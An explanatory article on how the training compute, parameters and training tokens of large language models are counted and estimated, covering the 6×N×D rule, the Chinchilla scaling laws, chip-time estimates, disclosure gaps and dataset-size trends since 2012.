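# Growth of training data and compute for large language models since 2012

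## What is counted: tokens, parameters and operations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. During training, the program processes a very large body of text, and a procedure keeps adjusting the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Tokens measure the amount of text, parameters measure the size of the model, and floating-point operations measure the amount of computation. Since 2012, the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year, while their training texts have grown from millions of words to tens of trillions. Researchers use these three counts to work out how fast the inputs to training are growing and how much less input a newer method needs for the same result.

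### One sentence through training

A token is usually a word or part of one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." in three ways. Splitting at spaces and punctuation gives six units, but every rare word then needs its own vocabulary entry, and words not seen in training have none. Splitting into single characters needs only a tiny vocabulary, but it gives 30 units, and longer sequences take more compute to process. Current models keep common words whole and split rare ones into parts, so "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den", and the sentence has seven tokens.

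OpenAI equates one token of English text with about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar ratio for one collection of web pages, which contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. Mistaking that word count for a token count would understate the number of tokens by a factor of 1.4. The factor differs for other languages and other ways of splitting text into tokens.

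At each position in the sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. If the model gives "beautiful" a 2% chance after "Leiden is", the loss is 3.9. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. The training program averages these losses over many positions.

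Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows the whole procedure in 200 lines of code. The program trains a model of 4,192 parameters on 32,000 first names, with a vocabulary of 27 tokens: the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start and end of a name. Before training, the loss is about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27, which is what random guessing would give. After 1,000 steps it is 2.37, the same as guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens. Random guessing among the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would give a loss of 10.8, so losses can be compared only when the text and the vocabulary are the same.

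Parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses to turn its input into a prediction. After computing the loss, the training program runs a second calculation, the backward pass, to find for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next piece of text.

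All this arithmetic has a price. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations again. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put training at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for training compute, the total number of FLOP:

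C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a language model that Google's laboratory DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters. Training it once on the seven-token sentence takes 6 × 70 billion × 7, or about 2.9 trillion FLOP. Its full training text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the rule counts only the parameters used. Training compute is a total number of operations, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, people also use "compute" for the chips themselves or for their speed in operations per second.

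So far the sentence has gone through pretraining, the first long phase, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. They may also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A figure for training compute normally covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

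### How loss falls as models and texts grow

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, tokens or compute increase. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this form to the losses:

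L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect model would have because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data.

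The published constants were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original figures. They refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because the exponent acts on such a large number.

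With the corrected constants, the formula can be used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of training compute by Hoffmann and colleagues' count.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
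| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of the total loss is irreducible, so Chinchilla's total is only slightly lower even though its reducible loss is about 14% smaller. Because the exponents are small, progress through size alone takes a lot of compute. Halving the parameter term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, halving the token term takes 6.7 times as many tokens, and doing both takes about 49 times the compute.

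*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls for treating such formulas as local empirical models, because their slopes can differ from one range of experiments to another.

### Two rules for splitting a budget

With a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's parameters halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss.

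The formula gives the best split between parameters and tokens for a fixed compute budget. Raising N by 1% shrinks the parameter term by about 0.35%, but D must then fall by about 1%, which increases the token term by about 0.37%. At the best split, the decrease and the increase are equal in absolute size, which happens when α times the parameter term equals β times the token term. For Chinchilla, the two products are nearly equal, at 0.0283 and 0.0275. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so a smaller model trained on more text would have done better on the same budget.

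Kaplan and colleagues had found a different rule two years earlier, in which the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so the same developer would increase each by a factor of 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while Hoffmann's gives about 32 times as many of each.

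Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the adjustments to the parameters as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. The loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss a run planned for that shorter length would reach, and this error helped skew their result towards adding parameters. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their newer rule by training Chinchilla, which answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The result is convincing, though it rests on a single pair of large models.

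People usually remember the Chinchilla rule as 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty published constants imply about 70, while the corrected ones give about 20, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. With the corrected values, a thousandfold larger compute budget lowers the best ratio by only about 16%.

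"Optimal" refers only to the training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers therefore train them on more tokens than the rule advises. Multiplying a model's parameter count by 20 therefore gives a poor estimate of how many tokens it was trained on.

### What an efficiency gain is

Both rules use the same kind of model and the same kind of text, yet one gives a better result with the same compute. Researchers measure such an improvement by comparing the compute each method needs for the same result. Method B has an efficiency gain of k over method A if it matches A's result with 1/k of the compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, where an algorithm is two times better if it reaches the same result with half the compute.

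Suppose a developer kept Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter and scaled up both parameters and tokens until the predicted loss fell to Chinchilla's 1.974. By the corrected formula, this would take about 427 billion parameters and 457 billion tokens, or 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinchilla needed 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so its better split between parameters and tokens cut the compute required by a factor of about 2. This figure is approximate because Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit fails for models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Gopher's ratio is not far above that.

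A factor of 2 can have several causes. Here the gain came from dividing the budget differently, not from a new kind of model. Cleaner text, a new design or distillation could produce the same factor. In distillation, the smaller model learns from a larger one, and the smaller model's count omits the substantial computation already done by the larger model. The yearly rate of such gains is usually called "algorithmic progress", which suggests that they come from algorithms, although better data may account for much of it. The term "software progress" covers both algorithms and data.

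A gain measured at one compute budget also may not hold at another. Ho and colleagues calculate that moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the size of the leading models of the time, depending on the model's scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, illustrates this in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) with a chart of capability against training compute. An improvement shifts the curve to the left, and the width of the shift is the efficiency gain. The gain is the same at every level of compute if the old and new curves are parallel, but it grows with compute if the new curve is steeper, which makes the improvement scale-dependent.

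Epoch AI cites experiments that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's efficiency gain was a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Applying the first figure at the larger scale, which uses thirty times more compute, would understate the gain by a factor of about four. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, so any error in the gain causes a proportional error in effective compute.

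### Yearly factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

Some authors express growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in months is

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 5 times a year this gives 8.32 / 1.61, or 5.2 months. In the other direction, g = 2^(12/T). If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, the yearly efficiency factor is 2^1.5, or 2.83.

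Figures that seem to disagree often agree once they are converted to the same unit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three estimates of software progress: a halving every 8 months, a factor of about 4 a year and a factor of about 3 a year. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and roughly 7½ months.

Converting a halving time to a yearly factor can also show that a figure is less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Those limits correspond to yearly factors of 5.3 and 1.8. Over four years, the central estimate compounds to a factor of 64, and the limits to 776 and 11.

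Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. If parameters and tokens each double every 12 months, compute quadruples in a year and so doubles every 6 months.

Researchers measure larger increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 5 times a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A scaling law in one variable is also straight when both axes are logarithmic, but only after subtracting the irreducible loss, E. Otherwise the curve flattens as the loss approaches E, and a reader may mistake this for a slowdown in the method.

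Logarithmic charts also make errors look small. On a chart that spans thirteen orders of magnitude, a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) is about 2% of the chart's height from its correct position.

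## Estimating the computing power used to train a model

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the chips' performance and running time. Epoch AI prefers the first method because estimates from chip time usually require a guess about how efficiently the chips worked, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models. When a developer discloses too little for either method, researchers use test scores, spending or remarks by executives instead.

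### Counting operations

In C ≈ 6 × N × D, two of the six operations per parameter are for the prediction and four are for the backward pass, which computes two results for each parameter. To calculate how to adjust the parameter, the program multiplies an error signal by the input and adds the product to a total. To pass the error signal back to the previous layer, it multiplies the signal by the parameter and adds that product to another total.

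Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists small exceptions. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass the signal to, so its backward pass takes only about as many operations as its forward pass. Adjusting the parameters also takes computation, but developers adjust them only once per large batch of text, so the added computation per token is negligible.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training:

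6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 10²⁰ FLOP, and converting OpenAI's petaflop/s-day figure with the rounded value gives a result 16% too high.

The rule works less well for small models. The original transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in embedding tables, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token without doing any arithmetic. In GPT-3, the equivalent table holds less than 1% of the parameters.

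Attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with others in the text, causes an error in the opposite direction. The rule misses some of attention's operations because their number depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters. By Epoch AI's layer formulas, the missing operations are less than 3% of the total for GPT-3, which read 2,048 tokens at a time. If the same model read 128,000 tokens at a time, they would be comparable in number to all the other operations combined.

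For a mixture of experts, N includes only the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. The model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The other experts take up memory but require no computation for that token in either the forward or the backward pass.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

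6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, rather than only those used on each token, would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would also make the training run look larger than that of Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters on every token. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 took about a twelfth of that.

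### Counting chip time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's operations per second, as stated by its manufacturer. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so utilisation is always well below 1.

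Epoch AI works through ImageGPT, an image model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days. One V100-day is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI did not specify the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company trained the model in 2020. If OpenAI used 32-bit numbers instead, the estimate would fall by a factor of eight, because the V100's ordinary peak speed in that format is about 16 trillion operations a second.

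Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI. The values it has collected for individual runs on many chips range more widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, with a reported peak of 62% for GSPMD, the software Google used to train LaMDA. Assuming 40% for GPT-3 would therefore have made the compute estimate 60% too high. One author assumes 10% for teams that make little effort to optimise. Measured values are scarce, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it split the growth of training compute into its components.

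This method can be applied to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, using leaked data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of the leak that gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30–50% utilisation, the run would have used between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The range spans less than a factor of two, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the leak was accurate.

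### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek published enough to try both methods on the same model. It reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia H800s, and 2.788 million in total, from which it also derived its much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the formats that matter here, about 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the pretraining hours would have yielded

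(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting operations gave 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two results agree if utilisation was 35%.

The compute estimate and the reported chip-hours support each other because they imply a utilisation of 35%, which is within the normal range. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would imply a utilisation of about 630%, which is impossible. If DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours by a factor of three, the true utilisation would be about 12%, which would be low for a company that had tuned its software so carefully. The comparison can therefore catch large mistakes or misstatements, but not an error of 20 or 30%.

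DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, at 1,979 trillion operations a second. Utilisation measured against that peak was 17%. Both percentages describe the same actual speed, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without the peak speed used to calculate it.

Manufacturers' data sheets can also mislead estimators because they often give a peak speed "with sparsity", which the chip reaches only if half the numbers are zero, in a regular pattern. Epoch AI considers this figure relevant only to running finished models, not to training them. The estimates below show how the choice of peak speed would change the result for someone who knew only DeepSeek-V3's pretraining hours and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation.

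| Peak speed used | Operations per second | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with counting operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.9–1.4 times |
| 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 5.7–9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7–2.9 times |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 1.1–1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5–5.8 times |

Part of the remaining difference between the methods comes from whether they count repeated operations. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. The chips perform these extra operations, but the factor of 6 leaves them out. A utilisation figure that includes them is higher than one that does not, so combining it with chip-hours gives a higher compute estimate for the same run.

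### When the developer discloses too little

When a model's size, amount of training text and chip-hours are unpublished, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known training compute, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. The estimate is the median across all available tests.

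Epoch AI tested the procedure on models whose compute was known by withholding those figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method underestimated Llama 3.1-405B (2.6 × 10²⁵ against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵) and overestimated DeepSeek-V2 (4.6 × 10²⁴ against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴). An overestimate is expected for a model that uses compute more efficiently than the models used to fit the curve, because the method counts every improvement in algorithms or data as extra compute. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, an estimate based on year-old models will be about three times too high.

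For this reason Epoch AI fits the curves only to relatively efficient models, and it declined to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it was estimating this way. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering. Estimates from test scores cannot be used to measure how scores depend on compute, because they are made by assuming that relationship. Epoch AI marks them in its database so that researchers can remove them.

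Other estimates rely on developers' remarks about training cost or relative compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converted to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Applying that percentage to Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. An error in the GPT-4 estimate can therefore affect the entries for other models.

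A prominent estimate of training compute can rest on many assumptions, as with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis of the resources used in training, Epoch AI started from what it knew about the training of Grok 3, assumed how far xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague".

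The two figures are only roughly consistent. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57% utilisation, which is above the usual range. At 30–50% utilisation, the same hours would yield 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either xAI used its chips unusually efficiently, or it did some of the work in 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates is somewhat off. Discrepancies of this size are normal for such estimates, but they are a reason not to treat small differences between Grok 4 and its rivals as real.

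Estimates that assume a model took more compute than its predecessor can also be wrong. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model as of December 2026. Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, so the operations cannot be counted from public information. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this was its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

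These details allow a plausibility check. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 10²⁰ operations a second and would need about 109 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶. The run would take 145 days at 30% utilisation and 87 days at 50%, which are believable lengths for a large run. But the check cannot confirm the figure. At 40% utilisation, a 60-day run would give 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations and a 180-day run 1.6 × 10²⁷, and "more than 100,000" sets only a lower limit on the number of chips.

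Estimators also have to check which unit a source is counting. In one line, PC Gamer calls the 100,000 chips 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 chips, so using that figure would overstate the compute by a factor of 72.

### How far off an estimate can be

Some errors come from different conventions for counting operations. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some software tools count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as manufacturers do when they state peak speed. Mixing the conventions changes a result by a factor of two, which an estimator can spot by checking whether a published figure is close to 3 × N × D instead of 6 × N × D.

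Even a correct count of operations can mislead if it ignores number formats. Epoch AI gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation is less precise and takes about half the chip time of a 16-bit one. As developers move to shorter formats, they get more FLOP from the same chips, so some of the growth in training compute since 2012 comes from this change in format.

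Post-training compute is the hardest part to estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, using about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and is then trained on them, but developers seldom report how many answers were generated. Chip time is a poor substitute because generating tokens one at a time leaves chips idle for longer than pretraining does. The missing count hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, since post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours.

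Reinforcement learning may greatly affect the compute estimate for Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but this ratio is of little use without the amount for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Assuming xAI left pretraining unchanged, Grok 4 would have taken 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's compute, or 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it made up 10%.

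The database is unclear about whether its compute figures include fine-tuning. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the figure as covering both pretraining and fine-tuning, while Epoch AI's guide describes a separate column for fine-tuning. The difference is too small to notice for most older models, but for reasoning models a user has to check the individual entry.

Because the inputs multiply, their errors do too, though independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an estimator trusts the number of chips to within a factor of 1.2, the duration to within 1.5 and the utilisation to within 1.3. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 2.3. If the errors are independent, the estimator can take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares of the logarithms, take the square root and exponentiate, which gives a factor of about 1.7. This method accounts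 only for ordinary inaccuracy, not for a false leak or a wrong peak speed.

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore represents a range of 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from about ten times the compute of GPT-3 to three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Each entry has a single grade for its compute, parameters and training text, set by the least certain of the three, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than its grade suggests.

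### Missing figures and the case for disclosure

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models from the 1950s onwards. It classes 1,102 as notable, for instance because they improved on the state of the art, had more than a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train. Our World in Data reports that about half of these notable models have no compute figure, and that many of those are the newest leading models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) finds that almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a crude estimate, and that developers have not directly reported compute for any of the leading models on the article's timeline.

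GPT-6 Astra therefore has the highest estimated training compute, but another company may have carried out a larger run. The models missing from the database also affect the growth rates that researchers fit to it, because they are mostly recent and trained with large amounts of compute.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

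Bachler (2026), writing with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina for Our World in Data, argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish how much compute they use to train each model. Bachler distinguishes two sources of progress, more compute and better know-how. Compute depends on chip factories, power stations and data centres that take years to build, so progress that relies on it could slow down. Progress from know-how faces no such limits and could leave governments little time to react. Outsiders cannot tell which source matters more without knowing how much compute went into each model. The companies already have the numbers, and Ritchie adds that they need them for regulatory reporting, so they could release them at once.

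In a comment on Ritchie's article, Kevin Lacker objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an older chip is not equivalent to one on a newer chip. Both points are correct, but they are weak reasons to withhold the figure. Differences in how companies treat multiply-adds or number formats change the total by a factor of about two, while the present estimates are uncertain by a factor of up to 30. A company could also remove most of the ambiguity by stating its number format and chip-hours with the total.

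The objection is stronger when companies count different stages as part of a training run. If one developer includes reinforcement learning and another leaves it out, their totals for otherwise identical models could differ by slightly more than a factor of two, judging by the Grok 4 example. A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to require separate figures for pretraining and post-training compute.

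## Counting the text a model was trained on

The D in C ≈ 6 × N × D is the number of tokens a model processes during training. Companies that publish their models' parameters usually state this number, but developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold it, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Published counts may not be comparable, because developers count at different stages, from the raw text collected to the tokens the model processed.

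### The record since 2010

Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes runs from September 2010 to August 2025. The later figures below come from developers' 2026 reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: *DeepSeek-V4*, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Motif 3* and *K2-Horizon*, which describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Date | Model or corpus | Words or tokens | Source |
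|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | RNN LM | 6.4 million | Epoch AI |
| December 2013 | One Billion Word | 1.0 billion | Epoch AI |
| 2015 | Penn Treebank, in models of that year | 0.93 million | Epoch AI |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 11 billion | Epoch AI |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 370 billion | Epoch AI |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | Epoch AI |
| April 2024 | Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | Epoch AI |
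| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 36 trillion | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| July 2026 | Solar Open 2 | 10 trillion | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | *K2-Horizon* |

Researchers kept testing language models on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, for years after much larger collections existed. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, so others rebuilt it as OpenWebText, using web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, according to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast.

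Epoch AI finds that the datasets used to train language models grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, doubling about every 6.4 months. In the table, the yearly factor is also 3.7 from GPT-2 to Qwen3, but it is 2.9 from RNN LM to Qwen3 and 2.5 from GPT-3 to Qwen3. Epoch AI's rate can differ from the rate between two models because it comes from a line fitted to all the models. Many of the models from 2015 to 2019 used only one or two million words, which lowers the early part of the line and makes it steeper.

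The trend has not continued among the open-weight models. If token counts had kept growing 3.7 times a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion, a model released in November 2026 would have used about 270 trillion, eight times the largest 2026 count in the table. Epoch AI lists a higher count, 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Such a large gap looks more like an estimation error than a real difference, so the 150 trillion figure is a poor basis for extending the trend.

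### Distinct tokens and processed tokens

In the database that Our World in Data draws on, training set size is the number of distinct examples, regardless of how many times each is used in training. The compute formula uses the total, including repeats.

GPT-2 shows how far apart the two can be. Epoch AI gives its training compute as 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters:

1.9 × 10²¹ / (6 × 1.5 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens

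That is 210 billion tokens, or about 19 passes over the 11 billion in the table. Using 11 billion in the formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 19. A small experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) repeated its data many more times. To get their models to memorise the training text completely, the researchers trained them on 39.3 billion tokens drawn from only 60 million distinct ones, about 655 passes.

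The number of distinct tokens in a dataset can also exceed the number processed in training. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens from a dataset that Epoch AI puts at 370 billion. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first training stage that was planned for about 8 trillion tokens and stopped after 6.4 trillion. Including the later stages, the model was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens of a planned 9.8-trillion-token mixture.

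Mixing counts of distinct tokens with counts of processed tokens distorts growth rates. Epoch AI's entry for GPT-2 counts distinct tokens, whereas its entries for recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 match the number of tokens the developer reports training on. If Qwen3's 36 trillion is also a count of processed tokens, it should be compared with the 210 billion tokens GPT-2 processed. Growth between the two models is then a factor of 2.3 a year, rather than the 3.7 given by GPT-2's distinct-token count.

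### One corpus, several honest counts

The web collection behind K2-Horizon contains 7.75 billion documents. The team removed duplicates, scored every document with three quality classifiers, and sorted the documents into five tiers by their highest score. It then built its training subsets from the top two tiers.

| What the count covers | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The whole collection, without duplicates | 6.75 trillion |
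| The top two quality tiers | 1.90 trillion |
| The top tier alone | 0.98 trillion |

A developer could truthfully describe this corpus as 6.75 trillion tokens or as 1.90 trillion. Four passes over the smaller set would give a third figure, 7.6 trillion, which is larger than the whole collection. Solar Open 2's developers likewise started with a pool of 20 trillion tokens and trained on a mixture of 10 trillion. Many of these collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to Epoch AI.

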